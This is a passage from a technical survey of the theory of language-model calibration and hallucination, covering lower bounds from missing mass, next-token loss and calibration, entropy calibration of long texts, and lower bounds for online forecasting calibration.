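The last column of the table barely changes because the lower bound on total variation distance derived earlier for birthdays doesn't subtract the error rate. Neither paper gives that bound. A slightly sharper version of it holds for any number of possible answers.

Consider an unanswered prompt with $R$ possible answers, and suppose for now that the target always gives the correct one, $a$. The total variation distance is then $1 - \pi(a \mid x)$. Averaging over the $R$ equally likely values of $a$ gives

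$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big] = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \pi(r \mid x) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{R},$$

because the model's probabilities add up to at most 1.

Allowing abstention changes the lower bound little. Suppose the target answers with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise says "I don't know", while the model answers with probability $\beta$. Any event gives a lower bound on the distance between the target and the model, so we can choose a convenient one.

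- If $\beta \le \alpha$, use the event that the response is $a$. The target gives it $\alpha$ and the model gives it $\beta/R$ on average, so the expected distance is at least $\alpha - \beta/R$.
- If $\beta > \alpha$, use the event that the response is either $a$ or "I don't know". The target gives it 1 and the model gives it $1 - \beta + \beta/R$ on average, so the expected distance is at least $\beta(1 - 1/R)$.

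Both are at least $\alpha(1 - 1/R)$. Weighting each unanswered prompt by how common it is and adding them up, we find that for any model trained on the sample,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big] \;\ge\; \text{missing mass} \times \Big(1 - \frac{1}{R}\Big),$$

where the average is over the unknown answers. If prompts have different numbers of possible answers, $R$ is the smallest.

The memorise-and-guess learner, which memorises what it saw and guesses evenly on the rest, meets this bound exactly. The bound therefore can't be improved, and by this measure no learner does better on average than this one.

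The direct bound also works when there are few wrong answers. For true-or-false questions, $R$ is 2, so the distance must be at least half the missing mass. The bound on δ subtracts $2/\min_x|\mathcal{E}_x|$, which is 2 when each question has one wrong answer. That makes the bound uninformative at any monofact rate.

Patterns that help a learner guess the answer lower the bound. If the target always answers and the possible answers aren't equally likely given the training data, the same averaging shows that the expected distance on an unanswered prompt is at least $1 - g$, where $g$ is the probability that the best single guess is correct. For birthdays, $g$ is 1/365. If a learner can infer someone's native language from their name and country 80% of the time, the minimum is 0.2. For addition, $g$ is 1 and the minimum is 0.

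A similar argument gives a much better bound on Jensen–Shannon divergence than the one Li and colleagues get from δ. When the target always answers, the divergence on a prompt is a convex, decreasing function of $\pi(a \mid x)$ alone, so the average is smallest when the model spreads its probability evenly. For birthdays, that minimum is 0.986 per unanswered prompt in base 2. With a missing mass of 0.4, the average divergence is at least 0.39. Using total variation distance and Pinsker's inequality would guarantee only 0.11.

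### Expected calibration error has no such minimum

Suppose each prompt asks whether a different person owns a dog, 30% of people do, and the prompt contains no information about the answer. A forecaster sees 10,000 questions with their answers and gives the share of owners among them as the probability of "yes" for every new person. Her expected calibration error is the gap between that share and 0.3. The standard deviation of the share is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/10{,}000}$, or about 0.0046, so her error will typically be about 0.005. With a million examples, it will typically be about 0.0005.

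Every question in this sample occurs once, so the monofact rate is 1. The forecaster gets no feedback and asks no questions, yet her expected calibration error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024) note in passing, in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, that one can always produce a calibrated predictor trivially by returning the sample mean.

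Suppose 30% of people own a dog, and a forecaster gives each person a 0.3 probability of owning one. Her average total variation distance from the target is about 0.42, because each person either owns a dog or doesn't. The best guess is "no", which is right 70% of the time, so a forecaster who always gives "no" probability 1 achieves the minimum distance of 0.3. Her expected calibration error is also 0.3.

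The sample-mean forecaster has little practical use, but its existence rules out any theorem of this kind for expected calibration error. A lower bound would need an added requirement, such as a minimum accuracy.

Areces and colleagues prove a lower bound for measuring the calibration error of a given predictor. They consider a "weak" calibration error, which weights the gaps between forecasts and outcomes by functions from a chosen class and takes the worst case. If the class has VC dimension $d$, the worst-case estimation error of any method using $n$ examples shrinks no faster than $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. Checking that a predictor is calibrated can therefore be harder than building one that is.

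### Independent prompts from one distribution

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the training examples are independent draws. Real corpora contain copies, which lower the monofact rate, and developers often remove duplicates before training, which raises it. The examples in this section and the next are illustrations, not published results.

Duplicating every document in a corpus lowers the monofact rate to 0, because no fact then occurs exactly once, but it doesn't change the missing mass. The bound on δ is then still true but uninformative.

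Removing duplicates is worse because it can make the bound false. Suppose a corpus has ten million sentences about the birthdays of a million equally common people. Each person appears about ten times, and the missing mass is only about 0.00005. Removing duplicates leaves about a million sentences, one for each person, so the monofact rate becomes 1. The version of the theorem that follows from the lemmas would then require the error rate and δ to add up to at least 0.88. But a learner that memorises all the sentences has almost no error of either kind. Using the theorem would require the counts from before the duplicates were removed.

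The bound also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it fails. That is plausible for unusual questions such as their example, "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training data and could lead some models into error. But error rates can also fall. If users ask mostly about famous people, most of the answers will be in the training data. When the two distributions differ, the missing mass in the direct bound is the share of users' questions whose answers never appeared in the training data. That share may be 0.1 even when the training corpus has a monofact rate of 0.4.

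The sample-mean forecaster starts with almost no expected calibration error, so a change of distribution can only increase it. If she learned from a town where 30% of people own dogs and then makes forecasts for one where 50% do, her error rises to 0.2.

### Several wordings of the same fact

Kalai and colleagues assume each fact can be written in only one way, as when a prompt specifies the date format. They expect more false statements if a fact can be written in several ways. This expectation is correct for a learner that treats each wording as a separate fact. They cite work by Lukas Berglund and others on the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

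If a learner does recognise paraphrases, counting each wording as a separate prompt makes the bound too high. Suppose there are a thousand equally common ways to ask for each of a million people's birthdays, and ten million training examples. Almost every wording in the training data appears only once, so the monofact rate is 0.99 when counted by wording, but about 0.00005 when counted by person. A learner that connects the wordings can answer nearly every question, so the bound computed from wordings is false for it. The bound fails because the answers to different prompts aren't independent, as in the addition example. Measuring a monofact rate therefore requires deciding when two prompts ask for the same fact.

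Different wordings of the same answer are less of a problem for the direct bound. Merging strings that mean the same thing can never increase total variation distance, so a lower bound on the distance between distributions over answers is also a lower bound on the distance between distributions over strings.

### False statements in the training data

Both papers assume that the target distribution assigns no probability to invalid responses. Kalai and colleagues argue that error rates should be even higher with realistic data, which contain falsehoods. Higher error rates strengthen their conclusion about errors but weaken the one about calibration, because the calibration bound subtracts the error rate. For example, if 5% of the statements in the target distribution are false, a model that copies the distribution perfectly has an error rate of 0.05 and a δ of 0.

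Li and colleagues define a response as valid whenever the target gives it a positive probability. If we keep this definition for data that contains errors, a common misconception counts as valid, and a model can have an error rate of 0 while repeating it. The inequality still holds, but its error rate no longer measures how often the model is wrong.

The definitions also assume that the prompt settles which responses are valid. Kalai and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Only the user knows which kind was meant, and counting facts in the training data would not reveal it. The question about India's "game minister" is ambiguous in the same way.

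### Abstention and retrieval

A target that abstains more often has a lower monofact rate and therefore a weaker bound. Suppose a developer trains a model on dialogues in which an expert gives the birthdays of public figures and says "I don't know" about everyone else. This target never gives a private individual's birthday, so those birthdays add nothing to the missing mass. A model that declines to guess them matches this target but would be miscalibrated against one drawn from obituaries and social media.

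Retrieval removes the condition on which the arbitrary-facts bound rests. A model with a search tool can fetch a document that contains the answer after training has finished, so its response is no longer independent of the facts missing from its training data. Suppose the search finds the correct answer to a fraction $\rho$ of unanswered prompts, weighted by how often the target answers them, and supplies no information about the rest. The direct bound becomes

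$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big] \;\ge\; (1-\rho) \times \text{missing mass} \times \Big(1 - \frac{1}{R}\Big).$$

With a missing mass of 0.4 and a search that succeeds 90% of the time, the minimum falls from about 0.4 to 0.04.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced false statements, but they don't regard it as a complete remedy. Their inequality relating errors in generating to errors in classifying still applies to a model that searches, since it holds for any distribution over responses. Search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. When a search finds nothing, a model tuned to do well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know" can still score higher by guessing.

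## What training on next-token prediction implies for calibration

Any mixture of errors and threshold calibration error δ can satisfy the monofact bound. But ordinary training penalises a large δ, so a base model should satisfy the bound mostly by making errors.

### δ as a slope of the loss

Developers train a base model to minimise its cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

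which is large when the model gives low probability to responses that actually occur. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so minimising this loss amounts to predicting each next token as well as possible.

Kalai and colleagues ask what happens to the loss under one simple change. Let $A$ again be the set of responses that the model rates above the threshold in the definition of δ. Multiply the probabilities of all these responses by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt still add up to 1. If $\pi(A \mid x)$ is the model's total probability above the threshold for prompt $x$, the new loss is

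$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_s) = \mathcal{L}(\pi) - p(A)\ln s + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ln\big(1 + (s-1)\,\pi(A \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The middle term is the gain on responses in $A$, and the last is the cost of rescaling. The slope at $s = 1$, where nothing has changed yet, is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}(\pi_s)}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = \pi(A) - p(A),$$

and its absolute value is δ. If the model puts too much probability above the threshold, the slope is positive, and an $s$ slightly below 1 lowers the loss. A model with a nonzero δ is therefore not at a local minimum, as long as the network is able to make this change.

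The earlier model answers every new birthday question with "I don't know" 90% of the time, while the target does so 60% of the time and otherwise gives the correct date, so the model's δ is 0.3. Dividing the probability of "I don't know" by 6 and rescaling brings it down to 0.6. This lowers the loss by 0.31 nats per response (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms) and reduces δ to 0. But the model now guesses dates more often, so its error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Its average total variation distance from the target stays at about 0.4.

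A model doesn't have to reach the minimum exactly for $\delta$ to be small. By Hoeffding's lemma, the best choice of $s$ lowers the loss by at least $2\delta^2$ nats. (This calculation is not in the paper.) If no rescaling lowers the loss by more than 0.001 nats per response, then $\delta$ is at most about 0.022.

The argument depends on measuring the loss on new text. Suppose a model only repeats its training documents, each with a probability above the threshold. All its output and all its training data are in $A$, so the slope of the *training* loss is zero. But if the missing mass is 0.4, only 60% of new documents are in $A$, and δ is 0.4. Kalai and colleagues suggest that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the threshold. For this model the comparison would give 0, so an auditor should use text the model hasn't seen instead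 of training samples.

Language model developers watch the loss on unseen text and usually stop training before it starts to rise, whereas developers of image classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often continue past that point. Nakkiran and colleagues point out this difference and think it explains why some image classifiers are severely overconfident and base language models mostly aren't.

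The same calculation gives a slope of $\pi(S) - p(S)$ for reweighting any set of responses $S$, not just $A$. At a local minimum, the model therefore matches the target's total probability on every set that the network can easily reweight. Total variation distance depends on every set, including the correct birthdays of people the training data never mention. No network can single out that set without information about the dates. So ordinary training can bring δ close to zero without changing the distance from the target.

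### Calibration over meanings

The set $A$ contains strings, but users mostly care whether a model's probability for an *answer* is reliable. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument to answers. They start from the function $B_x$, introduced earlier, which sorts every response to prompt $x$ into a class. Let $k^*_x$ be the class to which the model gives the most probability, and let $c_x$, the model's confidence, be that probability. The model is calibrated for $B$ if, at every confidence level $c$,

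$$\Pr_{y \sim p}\big[B_x(y) = k^*_x \;\big|\; c_x = c\big] = c.$$

When $B$ sorts responses by meaning, the definition is the forecaster's condition applied to the model's most common answer. $B$ can also sort responses in other ways, such as by first letter, and a model may be calibrated for one choice of $B$ but not another.

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.7 on some group of questions, but it is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string in the top class by 9/14 and rescaling lowers its confidence to 0.6. That reduces the loss by about 0.023 nats per question. In general, if the confidence is $c$ and the accuracy is $a$, multiplying the top class by $e^t$ changes the loss by

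$$\ln\big(1 - c + c\,e^{t}\big) - a\,t.$$

The expression is convex in $t$ and its slope at $t = 0$ is $c - a$, so leaving the model unchanged is best exactly when $c = a$.

Nakkiran and colleagues' main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated for $B$ if and only if reweighting the top class by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence cannot lower its expected loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is one whose expected loss these adjustments can reduce only slightly.

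The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model has already made every improvement that is easy for it to learn. In partial support, they cite a theorem by Błasiok and others, which shows that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then after minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks, those adjustments would reduce it only slightly. But this result applies to the network with the lowest loss in that larger family, which training may not find.

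### Predicting the answer before writing it

We still need to determine which adjustments are easy. The adjustments in the theorem reweight whole responses, but a language model can only change the probability of the next token. Suppose a model starts its reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Canberra", "Sydney" or "It", and its overall probability of naming Canberra is 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, it must adjust the first token's probabilities as follows.

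| First token | Original probability | Chance that the full response names Canberra | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

After "It", the same procedure lowers the chance of Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6. The total is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6, or 0.6. The rule behind these numbers is

$$\tilde\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \;\propto\; \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\,\Big(1 + (e^{t} - 1)\,g(x, y_{\le i})\Big),$$

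where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $y_{\le i}$ is the response including the candidate token, and $g$ is the probability that the completed response will fall in the top class. The amount $t$ depends on $g$ before the first token, which is the model's confidence.

The adjustment is therefore simple if the network can readily compute $g$. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can then produce the adjusted probabilities from the original ones. This requires the probability that the network's own response will end up at each answer, but not the correct answer. They conclude heuristically, without a proof, that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

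That condition can be tested without knowing the correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems. Each model answered in three styles: with a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning. For each combination of model and style, they sampled 50 responses per question and trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the network, to output the resulting distribution of answers immediately. Where the adapter came close to the model's distribution, the model's calibration error was small. The adapter did worst on the combinations with written reasoning and on the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and these had large calibration errors.

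The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one family of models and one dataset. Much of the pattern also seems to be a difference between reasoning and direct answers, and something else about reasoning could both harm calibration and make the answer hard to predict in advance.

### Predictions for base models, reasoning and rewards

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated over meanings when they answer directly, in a word or a sentence. It does not make calibration depend on model size. Nakkiran and colleagues' measurements mostly agree with the theory.

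Written reasoning can break the mechanism. On a hard maths problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem, and that is the reason for having it work through the problem at all. By the end of its reasoning the answer may be obvious, but the adjustment also depends on which answer the model would reach most often from the question alone, and how often. The theory doesn't predict whether the result will be overconfidence or underconfidence. (The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident when they reasoned first.)

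Tuning by reward removes a different part of the argument, the link between calibration and the loss, which holds for cross-entropy and similar losses. For the biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives heads probability 0.7. A model rewarded for each correct answer does best by always saying "heads", with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues claim only that their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward tuning, not that such tuning must cause miscalibration. The theory does give reason to expect calibration in models tuned on example responses with cross-entropy, at least on questions like those in the tuning data.

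There are limits even for base models:

- Strictly, the argument covers only the distribution on which the model was trained. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that pretraining data are varied enough for models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary question sets too. For a model to be calibrated on several sets at once, it must also be able to tell which set a question comes from.
- The target has to be correct. If 70% of texts repeat a misconception, a model that matches them will give it a probability of 0.7, though it is never true. Nakkiran and colleagues accordingly don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.
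- The prediction is about the top answer. Calibrating the model's entire distribution over answers would require a much larger family of adjustments, which they think is too large to learn.

None of this conflicts with the monofact bound, since the memorise-and-guess learner is calibrated over answers too.

### Entropy calibration

A short answer falls into one of a few classes, but a thousand-word story doesn't. For long texts, researchers compare the model's average uncertainty about its own text with its average loss on human text:

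$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[-\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\ln \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

A model $\pi$ is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss, $H(\pi) = \mathcal{L}(\pi)$. The entropy calibration error is the difference between the two, usually divided by the number of tokens.

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a loss of 0.76. It is overconfident, because its loss is more than twice its entropy, which is the loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. A model that gives heads probability 0.5 has an entropy and a loss of 0.69, so it is entropy calibrated although its probabilities are wrong. As with δ, a uniform model always passes. Every model with zero $\mathrm{Mis}_\infty$ is also entropy calibrated,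 since $-\ln\pi$ takes a single value within each group of responses that the model gives the same probability. The converse doesn't hold, because entropy calibration compares only two averages.

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced this comparison in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and found that entropy and loss did not match in the models of the time. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss or entropy per word, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on text it generated. The entropy per word started near the loss and rose as the generated text got longer.

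Training seems like it should remove this kind of miscalibration. Suppose we raise the probability of every complete text to the power $1 + \alpha$ and rescale. The slope of the loss at $\alpha = 0$ is $\mathcal{L}(\pi) - H(\pi)$, so a model whose entropy $H(\pi)$ exceeds its loss $\mathcal{L}(\pi)$ could lower that loss with a slightly positive $\alpha$. But the model again generates one token at a time, so to make this change it would have to estimate, for each candidate token, how uncertain the rest of the text would be after that token. Estimating this for a thousand words seems much harder than predicting whether a sentence will name Canberra, which may be why base models can be calibrated on short answers and not on long texts.

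### How small errors grow with length

Braverman and colleagues also proved a limit on how large the gap can be. Suppose the model's loss per word is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, texts have $T$ words, and the vocabulary has $M$ words. After mixing in a small share of random text, which keeps any probability from being too close to zero, they show that

$$\frac{1}{T}\big|H(\pi) - \mathcal{L}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\,\Big(\ln M + \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\Big).$$

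Unlike the monofact bound, this is an upper bound on the error, but it is weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, texts of 1,000 words and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 nats, it allows a gap of 4.8 nats per word, which is more than GPT-2's entire loss on real text (about 3.2). If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the right-hand side exceeds $\ln M$, the highest entropy per word that any model can have.

They give an example to show that the bound can't be much improved in the worst case. A model writes perfectly, except that before each word it has a $1/T$ chance of switching permanently to words chosen uniformly at random. The chance that it has switched by the end of $T$ words is

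$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{T}\Big)^{T} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

On average, about 37% of the words in a text the model generates are random, but this flaw hardly affects the loss. The model gives any real text of $T$ words at least $(1 - 1/T)^T$, or about 37%, of its true probability, so the flaw adds at most about 1 nat to the loss over the whole text. For a text of 1,000 words, that is 0.001 nats per word. If real text has an entropy of 3 nats per word and the vocabulary is 50,000 words, the entropy of the model's own text averages about 5.9 nats per word.

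Training exposes the model only to human text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. But the example doesn't explain why a trained model would make such a switch, since it could lower its loss by switching less often. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) suggest a possible reason. Human text contains many rare words, and a model that fits it must sometimes generate them. The model has seen little text that follows a rare word, so generating one may cause the switch.

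They study this in a simplified model that draws $m$ training tokens independently from a power law, in which the $i$-th most common token has probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$ (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the exponent above). The model then generates tokens at random from those it has seen. Once it generates a token that occurred exactly once in training, it derails, and every later token has $C$ nats of extra entropy. The chance of derailing at each step, $q$, is the number of tokens seen once divided by $m$, which is the monofact rate with tokens in place of facts.

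If derailing is rare, the extra entropy at step $t$ is about $qtC$. Adding this up over a text of $L$ tokens gives a total error of

$$q\,C\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2}.$$

Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total error and doubles the error per token. With $q = 0.0001$, the average extra entropy is 5% of $C$ for 1,000 tokens and 10% for 2,000.

### Changes with model size

For a large sample from a power law with $\alpha$ above 1, the expected value of $q$ is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 2, a hundred times as much data reduces $q$ tenfold, as in the earlier example of prompts with probabilities proportional to $1/i^2$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, more data hardly reduces $q$, because each larger sample contains new rare tokens. When the exponent of $m$ is −0.1, a tenfold reduction takes $10^{10}$ times as much data.

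Cao and colleagues tested this prediction on base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum, and solutions to programming problems. The models received 128 tokens of human text and generated up to 1,024 tokens. In the table, an exponent of 0 means the error doesn't change with size, and a more negative exponent means it falls faster.

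| Dataset | $\alpha$ measured in the data | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

At an exponent of −0.13, a model with 72 billion parameters has about half the error of one with 0.5 billion, and at −0.35 it has less than a fifth. The larger models predict human text better, but on articles and stories their entropy rises at nearly the same rate as that of smaller models.

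The measurements agree only roughly with the theory. They come from three datasets, and the two text datasets don't differ in the way the theory predicts. For Wikipedia, $\alpha$ is below 1, where the formula doesn't strictly apply because the probabilities of an unlimited vocabulary would not have a finite sum. The comparison also assumes that developers increase data and parameters in proportion, because the prediction concerns the amount of data while the measurements vary the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improve faster because of changes in their training data, but the details of that data are public only for Pythia.

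### Correcting the entropy without raising the loss

People can get long, coherent texts from language models by lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution over the next token, or by using an instruction-tuned model. Cao and colleagues found that both methods generally lowered the entropy but raised the loss on human text, so the models covered less of what people write. The temperature that removed the entropy error was similar for models of different sizes.

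Braverman and colleagues showed that this trade-off isn't necessary in principle. Raising the probabilities of complete texts to the power $1 + \alpha$ that minimizes the loss, then rescaling them, makes entropy and loss equal without increasing the loss. But rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible unless the texts are very short. They instead tried an approximation that looks one word ahead and accounts for how uncertain the model would be about the following word. In an LSTM, an older type of network, this lowered the perplexity of generated text by almost 20 points.

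The correction proposed by Cao and colleagues looks ahead to the end of the text. Let $F(x, y_{\le t})$ be the entropy of everything that the corrected model would write after $y_{\le t}$. The corrected probability of the next token is

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,1+\alpha_t}\; e^{-\alpha_t F(x,\, y_{\le t})}.$$

Lowering the temperature corresponds to the first factor alone, which suppresses all improbable tokens, including those that don't lead to high-entropy text. The second factor suppresses tokens that do. If two tokens are equally probable, but the text after one of them would have 300 nats more entropy, then with $\alpha_t = 0.01$ the second factor makes that token $e^3$, or about 20, times less likely than the other.

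The algorithm works backwards from the last token. At each token it chooses the $\alpha_t$ that minimises the loss, then fits a predictor of $F$ to use at the preceding token. The guarantee assumes that an efficient method can learn to predict $F$ from examples with a small average error $\eta$ on new text. If so, and if each $\alpha_t$ is chosen nearly exactly, the remaining entropy error is at most about $2\eta$ per token and the loss is no higher than before.

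Cao and colleagues think the assumption is plausible because neural networks are good at fitting functions of text, but they haven't tested how well a network can predict future entropy. They also describe the algorithm as impractical. It needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position, so 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50 million predictors, each trained on texts that the model must first generate.

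## Lower bounds when the forecaster receives feedback

Unlike the learners discussed so far, which train on a fixed sample and get no feedback on their later answers, the weather forecaster sees the outcome every day. Lower bounds have also been proved for her total calibration error over many days, but her average error per day can still shrink toward zero, even if an adversary controls the weather.

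### The forecasting game

The game lasts $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the forecaster states a probability of rain, $v_t$. At the same time, an adversary chooses the outcome $o_t$, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. Each then sees what the other chose. Both may randomize their choices and base them on all earlier rounds. The adversary may also know the forecaster's method, but not the probability she is about to state.

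Her cumulative calibration error is

$$\mathrm{Err}(T) = \sum_{v}\Big|\sum_{t\,:\,v_t = v}(o_t - v)\Big|,$$

where the outer sum runs over the different probabilities she has stated. Suppose she says 70% on ten days and it rains on five of them, and she says 20% on another ten days and it rains on three. Her forecasts called for 7 and 2 rainy days, so the errors are 2 and 1, and the cumulative error is 3 days. Dividing by the 20 rounds gives 0.15, which is the expected calibration error of her record.

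The forecaster has to randomise. If she follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out each forecast in advance and choose rain when the forecast is below 50% and no rain otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Days with the same forecast also have the same outcome, so their errors don't cancel, and her cumulative error over $T$ days is at least $T/2$.

### Errors of order √T and T^(2/3)

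The fair coin flips in the earlier example force a cumulative error of about $0.4\sqrt{T}$, or 400 over a million rounds. For more than two decades this was the best known lower bound.

The classic upper bound is of order $T^{2/3}$ and goes back to Foster and Vohra in 1998. Qiao and Valiant describe a short proof by Sergiu Hart that uses the minimax theorem. The theorem implies that if the forecaster can do well against every adversary whose strategy she knows, a single randomised method does equally well against all of them. We can therefore assume that she knows the chance of rain each morning.

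If the chance of rain is slightly different every day, a forecaster who states it exactly uses each probability only once, so her errors cannot cancel. She does better to round to the nearest multiple of $1/m$. Rounding adds at most about $1/m$ per day to her calibration error, or $T/m$ over $T$ days. Random variation adds more as $m$ grows. If she uses each of $m$ probabilities on $T/m$ days, the number of rainy days at each one differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{T/m}$, for a total of about $\sqrt{mT}$.

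For a million days, ignoring constants, a grid of 10 probabilities gives an error of 100,000 from rounding and about 3,000 from chance. A grid of 1,000 probabilities gives 1,000 from rounding and about 32,000 from chance. With 100 probabilities, both errors are 10,000. In general, the best grid for $T$ days has $m = T^{1/3}$ probabilities, which makes the total error of order $T^{2/3}$.

Hart's argument proves that a good method exists without constructing one, but practical methods with the same guarantee are also known. Qiao and Valiant give an example of one technique, forecast hedging, which they take from Foster and Hart. Suppose there have been at least one too few rainy days when a forecaster said 40%, and at least one too many when she said 60%. Even without knowing the chance of rain, she can reduce her expected error by flipping a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts.

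- If the day is dry, saying 40% adds 0.4 to her error and saying 60% removes 0.6.
- If it rains, saying 40% removes 0.6 and saying 60% adds 0.4.

On average her error falls by 0.1 whatever the adversary does.

### Early stopping and sidestepping

The weather that is worst for the rounding forecaster does not prove a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$, because other forecasters can have a much smaller error on it. For example, a million days might consist of 100 spells of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first spell, 2% in the next, and so on up to 100%. An honest forecaster, who states the true chance of rain each day, has an error of order 100 in most spells, or 10,000 in total. But a forecaster who says 50.5% every day, the average chance of rain, has a final error of only order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000. A forecaster could also reduce earlier errors by repeating an old probability when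 she knows that the weather will push its error back toward zero.

Qiao and Valiant overcame both tricks. They used *early stopping* against the constant forecast. After 250,000 days, the forecaster who always says 50.5% has predicted about 126,000 rainy days, but it has rained on about 32,500, so her error is about 94,000. If the adversary now makes every remaining day dry, she can never reduce it.

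The same trick works whenever the cumulative error reaches some value $B$, even if many different probabilities contribute to it. At least half of $B$ comes either from probabilities where it rained more often than forecast or from probabilities where it rained less often. In the first case the adversary sends rain every day from then on, and in the second it sends none. Errors in the chosen direction can't shrink, so the final error is at least $B/2$. To prove a lower bound, it is enough to show that the error is large at some point during the game.

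*Sidestepping* prevents the forecaster from using later forecasts to cover up earlier errors. Suppose the adversary starts with a 50% chance of rain, the forecaster says 50%, and it rains on more than half of those days. The adversary then raises the chance to 75%. If the forecaster keeps saying 50%, the excess of rainy days grows, so she can't repair the error. If it rained on fewer than half of the days, the adversary lowers the chance to 25% instead. After a period at 75%, the adversary moves to 87.5% if it rained more often than forecast, or to 62.5% if it rained less often.

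Each move halves the range of probabilities still available. After about 20 moves in a million-day game, the range is narrower than one in a million, and the forecaster can use a single probability for all of it. Protecting every error this way would give a lower bound no better than $\sqrt{T \log T}$. Qiao and Valiant therefore let the adversary return to regions it has left, which loses some errors but protects a large enough share of them.

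### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced the question of how many errors the adversary can protect to a simpler game on a row of $k$ empty cells. In each round, player A chooses an empty cell and player F writes + or − in it. A new sign erases every + to its right and every − to its left. A tries to maximize the number of signs that survive, and F tries to minimize it.

Each cell represents a chance of rain, increasing from left to right, and each round represents a spell of weather. A + means that it rained more often during that spell than the forecaster said it would. She could cancel that excess during a later spell with a lower chance of rain, so a later sign placed further left erases the +.

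With three cells, A can preserve two signs by starting in the middle, then moving right if F writes + and left if F writes −. The same halving strategy preserves all 8 signs in 8 rounds on 255 cells. Each further round requires about twice as many cells, which also limited sidestepping. Qiao and Valiant avoid this limit by nesting copies of the 255-cell game. With $255^n$ cells and $8^n$ rounds, at least $4.5^n$ signs survive.

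In terms of the number of cells $k$, a game of $k^\alpha$ rounds leaves at least about $k^\beta$ signs, with $\alpha \approx 0.375$ and $\beta \approx 0.271$. The adversary plays such a game in the background and divides the $T$ days into $k^\alpha$ equal spells. In each spell the forecaster has two options:

- She can stay within about $1/k$ of the true chance of rain. Luck then leaves an error of about $\sqrt{T/k^\alpha}$ in that spell, and the errors in about $k^\beta$ spells survive.
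- She can stray further than that on at least half of the days. This costs at least about $1/k$ per day, or $T/k^{\alpha+1}$ over the spell, and early stopping preserves it.

The adversary chooses $k$ so that the two options cost the same:

$$k^\beta\sqrt{T/k^\alpha} = \frac{T}{k^{\alpha+1}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{error of order } T^{c}, \qquad c = \frac{2\beta+1}{\alpha+2\beta+2} \approx 0.5287.$$

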